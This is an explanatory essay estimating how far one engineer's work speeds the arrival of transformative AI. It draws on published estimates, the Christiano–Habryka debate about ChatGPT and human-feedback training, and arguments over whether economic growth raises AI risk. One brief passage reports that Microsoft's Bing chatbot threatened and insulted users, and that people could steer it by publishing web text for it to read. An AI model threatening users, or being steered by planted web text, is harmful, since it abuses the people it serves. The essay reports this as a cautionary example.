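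Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute. Another thought adding engineers could slow a project down, because they would all have to review one another's code. They disagreed widely about how much it would help to use compute better. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating every bug ranged from 5 per cent to a fivefold speed-up of experiments.

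Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. Since 900^0.1 is about 2 and 900^0.44 is about 20, they imply an average elasticity between 0.1 and 0.44 over the whole 900-fold increase in labour. The researchers' typical answer, about 5 times, gives 0.24. The elasticity for one more employee today could be higher, because 900 times the labour would make compute far scarcer relative to labour. It could also be lower, because the copies are faster as well as more numerous, and making workers faster causes less duplication than adding workers. The sample is tiny, the interviews took place in March 2024, and the interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks.

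*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a stricter limit. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In their main model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will too. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the paper forecasts that models will reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues.

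In the main model, taken literally, a frontier researcher has an elasticity of zero, so her 26 minutes would disappear unless she obtained more compute or made experiments cheaper. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. They tested another part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted. But the models in each family share the same algorithms, so the test cannot show whether more researchers would have found better ones.

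In an appendix they add human researchers, using the labour share of 0.67 mentioned above. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Compute dominates the result because it has grown much faster than OpenAI's staff, which grew about 1.6-fold a year. But at that labour share, one per cent more staff adds twice as much research effort as one per cent more compute for experiments.

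We can also use this version of the model to check the 26-minute estimate. Because ideas get harder to find, the lead gained from an extra researcher eventually stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that one per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 0.95 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been. One per cent more researchers therefore makes them 0.64 per cent more efficient, and one extra researcher in 10,000, with a net share of one third, makes them about 0.002 per cent more efficient. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the product of the two grows about 14-fold. At that rate, a gain of 0.002 per cent takes about four minutes.

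So the frontier engineer's five years of work may bring transformative AI forward by four minutes instead of 26. The general engineer's effect shrinks in the same proportion if it also comes through better algorithms, which leaves the ratio at 600. The one-year tool's effect shrinks more if transformative AI is still far off. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of such adjustments is a few months. Even with a half-life of one year, a lead of 1.1 days would shrink to about 50 minutes after five years.

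There are several reasons to doubt that the limit is as strict as in their main model. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers told the forecasting project AI 2027 they would expect to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That implies an elasticity to compute of about 0.22. If compute were the only input and λ were 0.6, progress would be 75 per cent slower. Researchers can partly make up for scarce compute by stopping failed experiments early, testing ideas on smaller models and catching bugs before a run begins.

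Another argument involves an imaginary AI company with all the chips of a real one but a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. If chips alone set the pace, this company would progress as fast as the real one, which is very hard to believe. A defender of the limit can answer that labour mattered until it reached roughly today's level and that adding more would now achieve little, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

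History seems to support the same conclusion. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by a far larger factor than the number of researchers. If each researcher needed a fixed amount of compute, one of the two would now be so plentiful that more of it would be worthless, yet companies pay a lot for both. The best reply is that researchers need experiments close in size to a frontier training run. Companies may not be able to run more of these than before, because training runs have grown too. As an example of why size matters, one of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2, so researchers who tried it only on small models could have abandoned it.

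Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute was inconclusive. Until there is a better measurement, the companies' spending is probably the best guide to the value of one more engineer. They pay very high salaries to compete for researchers while also trying to buy more chips, so the elasticity of software progress to staff is unlikely to be near zero or near one. The elasticity would fall if they hired much faster than they added compute.

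### AI agents that do research

AI agents now do much of the work that a new engineer might have done. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on such agents, which rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that rate comes to $150,000, about what an experienced engineer might earn.

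The companies report all these figures about themselves and also sell the agents, and none of the figures measures research progress. The closest attempt to measure it starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to this number, and each implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

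Anthropic's technical staff gave a higher figure in a survey the company published in April, estimating that Claude made them about four times as productive. Such surveys deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and added that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. By August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

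These claims need not conflict, because the speed of research rises by less than each researcher's output. If each researcher does twice as much work and the elasticity is 0.5, research goes 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take the full fourfold gain in output.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At recent rates, a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score, and a one per cent rise in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about one per cent. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065).

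Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, the gain per point seems to be rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

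Other things being equal, an engineer's early lead shrinks over time if feedback is below the same threshold of 15 per cent per point, and grows if it is above. Feedback of 9 per cent would slow the shrinking by a little over half. If transformative AI arrives during a rapid acceleration caused by AI itself, the fast pace doesn't cancel the effect of earlier work, because the lead grows along with the pace.

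How much one more person speeds up progress now depends on whether agents can do the same tasks. Suppose 10,000 researchers work alongside agents that do the work of another 90,000. If the elasticity for the combined pool is still 0.3, one more person is a tenth as large a fraction of it, and her 26 minutes fall to 2.6. Hyperdimensional forecasts that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce, counting agents, will reach tens and then hundreds of thousands. Her net share may fall too, since a company that can't fill a post could run more agents instead.

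But agents raise the value of people who do what agents can't. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a project once took 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of planning and review, and agents cut the coding to 2 hours. Before agents, halving the time for either part would have shortened the project by 25 per cent. Now halving the time for planning and review shortens it by 45 per cent, while halving the coding time shortens it by less than 5 per cent.

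People's advantage at the harder tasks may not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. Results from the nanoGPT contest fit that picture so far. METR gave six AI models an already well-optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small improvements. But Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than its human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. If results like that hold up outside the company, agents will soon compete with people at the harder tasks too.

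Agents also make it less likely that a general tool will outweigh years of frontier work. The 1.1-day estimate is based on the assumption that frontier researchers would otherwise have waited a year for a substitute. If they could describe what they needed and have an agent write it within a week, the same tool would bring transformative AI only about half an hour closer. The programmer would then have an advantage only if they noticed a need that nobody at the frontier companies had noticed.

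## Published estimates and the disputes over them

Nobody has measured the inputs to the formula, but a few people have guessed its result directly. Most of their guesses come from forum discussions soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They appeared in comments and footnotes with little supporting calculation, so the best available check is whether the numbers are consistent with each other.

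### Christiano's guess about his own work

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, largely on training models from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

In a footnote to a defence of this research, Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he did that work, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He described both figures as wild guesses.

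The percentage and the days do agree. If "a few tenths" means 0.3 per cent and the period was four years:

0.003 × 4 years = 0.012 years, or about 4.4 days

The answer is about three days at 0.2 per cent and about a week at 0.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that a lead gained in 2018 is still the same number of days when powerful AI arrives. If companies have since bought enough chips to make progress ten times as fast, and nothing has enlarged the lead, it shrinks from 4.4 days to about ten hours. The agreement between the two numbers is also weak support for the guess, since Christiano may have derived one from the other.

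His ranking gives a separate check. If 100 people each sped up progress by at least 0.3 per cent, their effects add up to at least 30 per cent. The marginal effects of everyone in a field add up to its elasticity, because each of *N* people adds *ε* ÷ *N* on average. With the elasticity of 0.3 used earlier, those 100 people would account for the whole effect, leaving nothing for everyone else. The guesses are more consistent if Christiano ranked well inside the top hundred, or if people made more difference when the field was young.

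Christiano's guess of a shift of about a day for each year of work is some 300 times the figure for the frontier engineer in the earlier example, who saved 26 minutes in five years. The size of the field could explain most of that gap. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a net share of one third, the formula gives 0.3 per cent, or about a day a year, if about 33 people of Christiano's ability were doing the work. With a net share of one, it gives the same result for 100 people. Either number is plausible for work on large language models in 2018, but thousands of people do such work now, so his guess is a poor guide to what a new recruit would add today.

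In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano gave a general reason to expect safety researchers to have little effect on the speed of AI progress. He said that even if he spent all his time advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of the work that people would find lacking if AI advanced too fast. Someone replied that if safety researchers are right about AI, they have probably understood something about its development that most of the field has missed, so a few of them might speed up progress as much as a far larger number of ordinary researchers.

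The history of the leading companies gives this reply some support. In a later forum discussion, one participant pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge part of the past decade's progress and have had close ties to safety researchers from the start. If helping to found those companies counts as frontier work, safety researchers did a significant fraction of it. Another participant answered that safety researchers had mattered so much because few other people then took AGI seriously, and that one more person who does should matter less now that many do. Both could be right, since the first point is about the group's past effect and the second is about the effect of adding one more person now.

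Christiano thought the stronger case against his work at OpenAI was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all. He considered the contribution of human feedback less important, and this was his main disagreement with Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI risk.

### How far ChatGPT moved the date

Habryka argued that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities would have. He thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of this effect to training from human feedback, which he saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within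 two months.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, which he put at between $200 billion and $500 billion. About $100 billion of this went into new organisations, and companies such as Google and Microsoft spent the rest internally. Against that total, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Once he learned this, Christiano said he would probably agree with the figure.

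A participant in the same discussion thought the total far too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion a year on AI, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI. Each had roughly 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. The participant guessed that the major companies together would spend more like $50 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 20 per cent. Even with the $10 billion fixed, this disagreement over the total could have changed the percentage by a factor of four to ten. $10 billion would now be about 1.4 per cent of what four large technology companies planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

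Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2 to 5 per cent in total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. If progress rose in proportion to investment, one year at 2 to 5 per cent more would gain between 7 and 18 days. For a 5 per cent increase to gain less than a week, the elasticity of progress with respect to investment must be below about 0.4, which is close to the values in the previous section. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that its release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

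Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies.

Applying his multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the race would have to account for another five or six. A one-in-ten chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by about a year would add that much. Neither man gave such a figure, but much of the higher estimate could depend on an unlikely outcome like this, which nobody can observe directly.

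Habryka and Christiano started far apart, but their final ranges differed by a factor of 2 to 16. Habryka said his answer was not enormously far from Christiano's. Most of the remaining disagreement is about where the extra money went and how companies responded to one another.

### What would have happened without human feedback

The two disagreed more deeply about what OpenAI and its rivals would have done if nobody had developed training from human feedback for the sake of safety. Christiano expected that others would have developed the method once it mattered commercially. He also thought that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused much the same excitement as ChatGPT did. He attributed that excitement to ChatGPT being easy to use and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably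 when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Christiano suggested describing ChatGPT's effect in terms of how much investment it moved forward in time, and how far. Suppose ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4, released about three and a half months later in March 2023, would have raised it by the same amount. ChatGPT then added only three and a half months of the increase, or about $2.9 billion. If the public would otherwise have taken another two years to notice, ChatGPT added $20 billion. The estimate can therefore depend more on how long a substitute would have taken than on the disputed starting figure of $10 billion.

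Habryka thought other companies would have taken a long time to develop training from human feedback on their own. He said that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other company focused on making AI more capable that had set up its own. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years. The longer gap supports his argument, because rivals went even longer without copying the method.

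Christiano replied that the team that built ChatGPT, under the OpenAI researcher John Schulman, would have done this or something equally good without him. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if persuaded that it would speed up AI. Independent work at other companies would have been better evidence. Rivals' inaction is also hard to interpret, because they may not have seen the value of the method, or their language models may not yet have been good enough for it to matter.

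Other participants looked for evidence in models trained without the method. OpenAI had trained one language model on highly rated example answers, and had also trained its successor with human feedback. Christiano cited side-by-side comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two models, and companies care about more than average quality, since a chatbot that usually answers well can still be impossible to sell if it sometimes abuses its users.

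Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to show this problem in February 2023, when it threatened and insulted some users. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without human feedback, and concluded that the next best method did not produce a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, arguing that it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not. It could also search the web, so people could influence it by publishing text for it to find. The two chatbots differed in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

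Habryka also remembered safety researchers defending this work in earlier conversations, partly because nobody else was likely to do it. They can't claim the safety benefits on the grounds that others were unlikely to do the work, then dismiss its effect on progress on the grounds that others were likely to. Christiano avoids this contradiction because he claimed only to have done the work sooner than someone else would have. On that view, both the benefit and the harm last until someone else would have done it. Their sizes can still differ, for example if safety researchers used the extra time and companies did not yet care about the work.

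### Why effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more change in investment than actually occurred. ChatGPT was only one of many causes, along with the existence of OpenAI, the choices of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the unexpected success of the Transformer design and the release of GPT-3. If each is credited with tens of billions of dollars, the sum may soon exceed the total change in investment.

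He then pointed out that the calculation works differently, which favours Habryka. Habryka guessed that AI investment varies from year to year by about half its total, or $100 billion to $250 billion. The standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and the variance is its square. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up to the standard deviation.

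Take a standard deviation of $100 billion. A cause that raises or lowers investment by $10 billion has a tenth of that standard deviation but only a hundredth of the variance:

(10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01

Some causes raise investment while others lower it, so most of their effects cancel. This means 100 independent causes can each have an effect one-tenth the size of the total standard deviation, whereas adding the effects directly would allow only ten. If the standard deviation is $250 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion accounts for only 0.16 per cent of the variance. Habryka had calculated that it accounted for 8 to 20 per cent of the variation due to new products, so the correction makes his claim look much more modest.

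The correction assumes that the causes were independent, but they were not. Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-3, and without GPT-3 there would probably have been no ChatGPT. Causes that tend to push investment in the same direction cancel each other out less, so fewer of them fit.

Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total when several inputs are each essential. Suppose that ChatGPT would have attracted nobody if it had lacked either a strong language model or a free chat page. The team behind each could truthfully claim a counterfactual effect of $10 billion, although their combined effect is also $10 billion. Anyone who adds up separate estimates for data, tools, chips and staff may therefore count the same progress several times.

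### A dollar on applications and a dollar on AGI research

Habryka also made the comment quoted in the opening section, a random guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He used this ratio to explain why money attracted by ChatGPT should count three to five times as much as other AI investment. It is the most direct comparison of general work with frontier work among the estimates here, but he gave no data or range for it.

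His two guesses are at least compatible. Suppose a tenth of ordinary AI investment went into AGI research and the rest into applications. If a dollar of AGI research counts as 1 and a dollar of applications as 0.1, the average dollar counts as:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A dollar spent entirely on AGI research would then do about five times as much as the average dollar. A multiplier of three would mean just over half of the money ChatGPT attracted went into AGI research, and a multiplier of five, nearly all of it.

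Habryka's figure of a tenth can also be checked against the money that applications pass on to frontier developers. In an earlier example, an application start-up spent 40 cents of each dollar it raised on rented models. If half of that is left after the cost of running the models, 20 cents reach the developer's budget for research and training. That alone makes a dollar spent on applications worth 20 cents of AGI research, twice Habryka's figure. A tenth would match a start-up that spends only 20 cents on rented models, and it could also be right for the first start-up if its competition for engineers and chips cancels half of the benefit. A tenth is probably too high for ordinary databases, which pay frontier developers little or nothing.

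A ratio per dollar can differ greatly from a ratio per worker, because frontier work costs much more per person. In an example with invented figures, a frontier company spends $3 million a year on each researcher, $900,000 in pay and $2.1 million in compute. An application firm spends $300,000 a year on each employee, nearly all of it in pay. The frontier company spends ten times as much per person, and its spending speeds up AGI ten times as much per dollar, so its average researcher speeds up AGI 100 times as much as the application firm's average employee.

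That average includes the chips the researcher uses, but the company may not buy more chips when it hires her, in which case she only shares the existing ones with her colleagues. Suppose the company divides its budget so that another dollar of pay is worth about as much as another dollar of compute. Hiring her then adds only as much as $900,000 of frontier spending would, and the ratio falls to 30. A tenfold ratio per dollar could therefore mean a 30-fold or a 100-fold ratio per worker, depending on whether the company buys more compute when it hires her.

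The calculation in the previous section gave a ratio of 600 between workers. Habryka's tenfold ratio would match that only if frontier work cost 60 times as much per person. But the two figures need not conflict, because the calculation covered general work of every kind and most general engineers do not build AI applications. If Habryka's guess is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the 30-fold ratio could be from 10 to 90 and the 100-fold ratio from about 33 to 300.

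### The cost of a 400-hour project

The forum post *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* estimates the harm done by a typical small machine learning project. BOTEC stands for "back-of-the-envelope calculation". An engineer's plan to automate part of programming prompted the post, which assumes that such work speeds up AI. By its estimate, a typical project shortens the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or about 370 hours of life for each hour of work.

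The calculation starts with 0.2 years of full-time work, or 400 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. The total loss is 17 years, or about 149,000 hours, which is roughly 370 hours lost for each hour worked. The ratio is so large for a side project because the loss is summed over eight billion people, who each lose an average of 0.07 seconds.

A calculation of this kind also needs estimates of how much sooner advanced AI would arrive and of the chance that AI kills everyone. If the only harm is that people would die sooner, the expected loss per person is the shift in arrival date multiplied by that chance. One can then work back from the 0.07 seconds to the implied shift.

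| Assumed chance that AI kills everyone | Date shift from the project | Date shift from a full year of such work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 6.7 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 10 per cent | 0.67 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| 50 per cent | 0.13 seconds | 0.67 seconds |

The shifts would be even smaller if AI arriving sooner made a catastrophe more likely, because each second sooner would then cause more deaths. So 17 years of lost life is consistent with a shift of less than a second, and the 17-year figure is large mainly because so many people are alive.

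One reader objected that a typical project is a poor guide to a particular one, because the main danger comes from work that advances the frontier. Most other AI work might even slow frontier progress by keeping people busy elsewhere, though it might also draw more people into the field. For this project, the reader wanted to know whether researchers at the largest AI companies would use the tool to automate part of their own work.

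The post's author agreed that if frontier work matters much more than other work, the average project is not informative about this one. The engineer might even be delaying advanced AI by building a tool at home, but only if they would otherwise have joined a frontier company. The author noted that they might otherwise have done no AI work at all.

An average can be very misleading here. Under the figures assumed earlier, 10,000 frontier engineers each bring transformative AI about five minutes closer per year of work, and a million general engineers each bring it about half a second closer. The average is about 3.6 seconds, which is seven times too high for a general engineer and nearly 90 times too low for a frontier engineer. It is close to the 3.4 seconds in the middle row of the table only by coincidence, and both figures rest on assumed numbers.

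Another reader complained that the calculation counted only harms, which would make any project look bad. The author answered that the engineer presumably already knew the project's benefits, and that these were unlikely to be as large as the harms. That comparison depends on how far the project shifts the date of advanced AI and on the value assigned to each day. The author later noticed that earlier AI might be good for people if nobody can do much to make it safer or less safe, which would turn the calculated loss into a gain.

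### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

More recent estimates tend to cover whole companies' productivity, because AI agents now do so much of the work. The interviews Forethought published can suggest an elasticity, but they don't give the effect of one engineer.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for staff using its Mythos Preview model. The claim could mean several things, but on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI help but did four hours' work in every hour, at the same quality and without tiring. Redwood Research finds it unclear how firmly Anthropic holds this view. The post's author would expect advanced AI much sooner if the claim were true.

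A fourfold gain for the whole company does not show how much one more engineer adds, even if the figure is right. Suppose 10,000 researchers and their agents do the work that 40,000 people would have done without AI. If each researcher is four times as productive and a new engineer would be too, she still adds one part in 10,000, and she moves the date by the same 26 minutes as before if the other inputs don't change. Her effect is smaller if the agents work independently of the staff, as in the earlier example of agents doing the work of another 90,000 people. A survey of how much more staff get done can't distinguish these cases, because the company's total output is the same in both.

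### The estimates side by side

The table includes the adviser's estimate from *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, which divided progress equally among the authors at one conference.

| Estimate | Result and unit | Date | Kind of work | Treatment of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours | 1/6,000 more people per researcher | 2021 headcount | AI research of all kinds | None |
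| Christiano on his own work | A few tenths of a per cent faster progress; a few days in about four years | 2023 or later, about 2017–2020 | Frontier research | Implied, since he guessed how much he changed the date |
| Christiano on ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks for one release | 2023 | Application made by a frontier company | Included; he expected a similar surge of interest soon anyway |
| Habryka on ChatGPT | About $10 billion of investment; 8 to 16 weeks for one release | 2023 | Application made by a frontier company | Included; he doubted that others would soon have done the same |
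| Habryka on spending | One-tenth as much acceleration per dollar | 2023 | AI applications compared with AGI research | Not stated |
| *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* | 17 years of life per project; 370 hours per hour worked | Undated | Typical small machine learning project | Left open; depends on what the engineer would otherwise do |
| Forethought | Progress 2 to 20 times as fast | Interviews in 2024 | Frontier research with abundant AI labour | Does not arise, since the whole workforce changes |
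| Redwood Research on Anthropic's claim | 4 times the output per employee | 2026 | Frontier research and engineering | Does not arise, since it compares the same staff with and without AI |

Only three of these estimates can be converted into how far one person's year of work moves the arrival of advanced AI. Christiano's guess comes to about a day. The adviser's 1/6,000 comes to 88 minutes if progress rises in proportion to headcount, and 26 minutes if the elasticity of progress with respect to headcount is 0.3. The 400-hour project comes to about three seconds if the chance that AI kills everyone is 10 per cent.

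Christiano's figure is therefore nearly 30,000 times the project's, but that ratio compares one of the most influential people in a small field with someone doing an average project in a much larger one, so it does not show how frontier work compares with general work. Dividing the weeks attributed to ChatGPT by the number of people who built it would not give a fair comparison either, because if the release needed several of their contributions, losing any one of those people might have delayed it almost as much as losing all of them.

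## Whether earlier arrival does harm, and how much

Making transformative AI arrive seconds or minutes sooner is harmful only if earlier arrival leaves the world worse off. The best-known argument that it does began with the broader question of whether people worried about AI should want the whole economy to grow more slowly.

### The case for slower growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found a nonprofit that studies AI risk, discussed economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He accepted that growth is ordinarily very good for people but suspected that it lowered the chances of AI turning out well for them. FAI stands for "friendly AI", which keeps goals that are good for people even as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky imagined a race between people building friendly AI and people building AI without that safeguard.

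He thought building friendly AI would require a theory of how a system can improve itself without changing its goals, and a way to give it the right goals to begin with. He expected this to take a long series of insights, each depending on the one before. He thought developers of unfriendly AI could more easily combine work from many separate teams, and would gain more from extra computing power.

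A hundred teams can finish a project with a hundred independent parts in about a hundredth of the time one team would take, but a hundred mathematicians may still need nearly ten years to find a ten-step proof if each step takes a year. Economic growth pays for more teams and more chips, so it speeds up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI, on the view that friendly AI depends more on work that must be done in sequence.

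Yudkowsky expected the objection that growth also gives charities more money for safety research and produces more geniuses who could work on it. He replied that the rest of the AI field would gain money and geniuses too, and that anyone who counts only the good effects can make growth look safe. He thought deliberately slowing the economy would be risky and have very little effect, and he wasn't proposing it. An addition to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* frames the practical question as whether a good person should avoid or seize chances to help the economy grow. The database engineer is in much the same position, since she is only deciding whether to help.

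Another participant in the discussion, Wei Dai, illustrated the argument with invented numbers. In this example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000. People currently do 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. If the economy never grows, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives after about 35.

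In both cases, safety researchers have done only about 100 of their 2,000 units when unfriendly AI arrives, because they do one unit for every ten done toward unfriendly AI. Faster growth therefore leaves them no further behind, but it removes 65 years in which something might have changed the odds. Yudkowsky thought the most likely change was that the movement of people worried about AI would keep growing faster than the economy.

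Suppose, in Dai's example, that safety work grows by 10 per cent a year whatever happens to the economy. Without economic growth, researchers finish their 2,000 units in about 56 years, long before the deadline. Economic growth leaves them only 35 years, in which they complete about 270 units. Another participant pointed out that the result depends heavily on how much economic growth speeds up the movement's own growth. But even if it raised the growth of safety work from 10 to 15 per cent a year, researchers would complete fewer than 900 of the 2,000 units in time.

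### Replies from the growth debate

Katja Grace, another writer on the future of AI, accepted the rest of the argument but replied that growth should make research less parallel. If the population stays the same size, a more productive economy means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided among themselves, without each newcomer having to learn the subject from scratch. Growth in effect gives the researcher more time, as when a self-driving car frees the hours she would have spent driving.

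Whether Grace is right depends on how growth speeds up research. If it makes every researcher 25 per cent faster, a chain of insights that would have taken 40 years takes 32, but so does a rival project that would have taken 40, so neither gains on the other. If growth adds more researchers and chips, the project whose work is easier to divide gains more. Frontier AI has mostly grown by adding researchers and chips, but that happened because money moved into AI, so it is better evidence against investing in AI than against growth in general.

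Others doubted that safety research is so hard to divide. One participant said that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that would naturally proceed step by step. Another suspected that people tend to overestimate how serial their own work is, and proposed asking them whether they would rather have two copies of themselves for six months or one for a year. A safety researcher who would choose one copy for her own field but two for other fields may know less about those fields.

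Much of the safety research since 2013 also looks different from the long sequence of theoretical work that Yudkowsky expected. Researchers test existing models for dangerous behaviour or train them on human feedback, and many teams can do this at once. Someone who shares his view could reply that these experiments don't solve the problem he described. But if they do help, safety researchers also benefit from extra people and chips.

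Paul Christiano objected that the argument needed too many things to be true. He listed five:

1. The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly or unfriendly.
2. The outcome will be settled soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. It depends on whether researchers have a theory of stable goals.
4. The main difficulty in finding that theory is the number of steps in sequence.
5. One per cent more economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel AI work is.

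Christiano thought nobody could defend giving any of these five claims more than an even chance of being true, and he put the chance that all five are true at less than 1 per cent. He guessed that even if they were all true, a year of 1 per cent higher productivity would make the future only 0.002 per cent worse. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of less than 0.00002 per cent, which other effects of growth could easily outweigh.

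Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. He thought the second claim was irrelevant and treated the third and fourth as one. He gave odds in favour of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 for the first claim, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the combined claim, and at least 10 to 1 for the last. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives roughly 50 to 66 per cent, more than fifty times Christiano's estimate.

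Much of this gap came from a disagreement about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its own AI so quickly that the rest of the world would have no time to respond. In that case, little would matter except the safety research already finished. Christiano thought this unlikely, so on his view education, good government and peace could affect the outcome far more.

Christiano also argued that growth is beneficial because it speeds up some things more than others. Speeding up everything equally would change nothing. But growth gets people what they are working for sooner, while natural disasters come no faster and wars and accidents speed up less than proportionally. A faster-growing world should therefore have had more education and fewer wars by the time it reaches transformative AI. Yudkowsky asked for a specific way in which this would make AI safer. Christiano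 suggested that a team deciding whether to run an AI might be more likely to make the right choice and wait.

This defence covers growth as a whole and is weaker for general information-processing work. One participant observed that technological growth is what matters, and that it can diverge from economic growth, as in a cold war between China and the United States, which would slow both economies but speed up military research. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other effect could outweigh the effect of growth. He was also much more confident that slower progress in computer hardware would help than that slower economic growth would.

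Another participant, posting as RHollerith, made one of the few direct guesses about general work. He ranked a better programming language as much worse than a typical advance of the same economic value, and about half to two-thirds as bad as an equally valuable improvement in general-purpose hardware. He gave no calculation, but the order is plausible because AI developers use programming languages and chips more than they use most other products. So someone can think economic growth is good on balance and still doubt that better programming languages are.

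### Other dangers and Christiano's uncertainty

Two years later, Christiano weighed the danger that faster progress would leave society less prepared against its possible benefits. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), one benefit was that people could use AI to deal with other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Because of such benefits, he was unsure whether faster progress would be good or bad overall.

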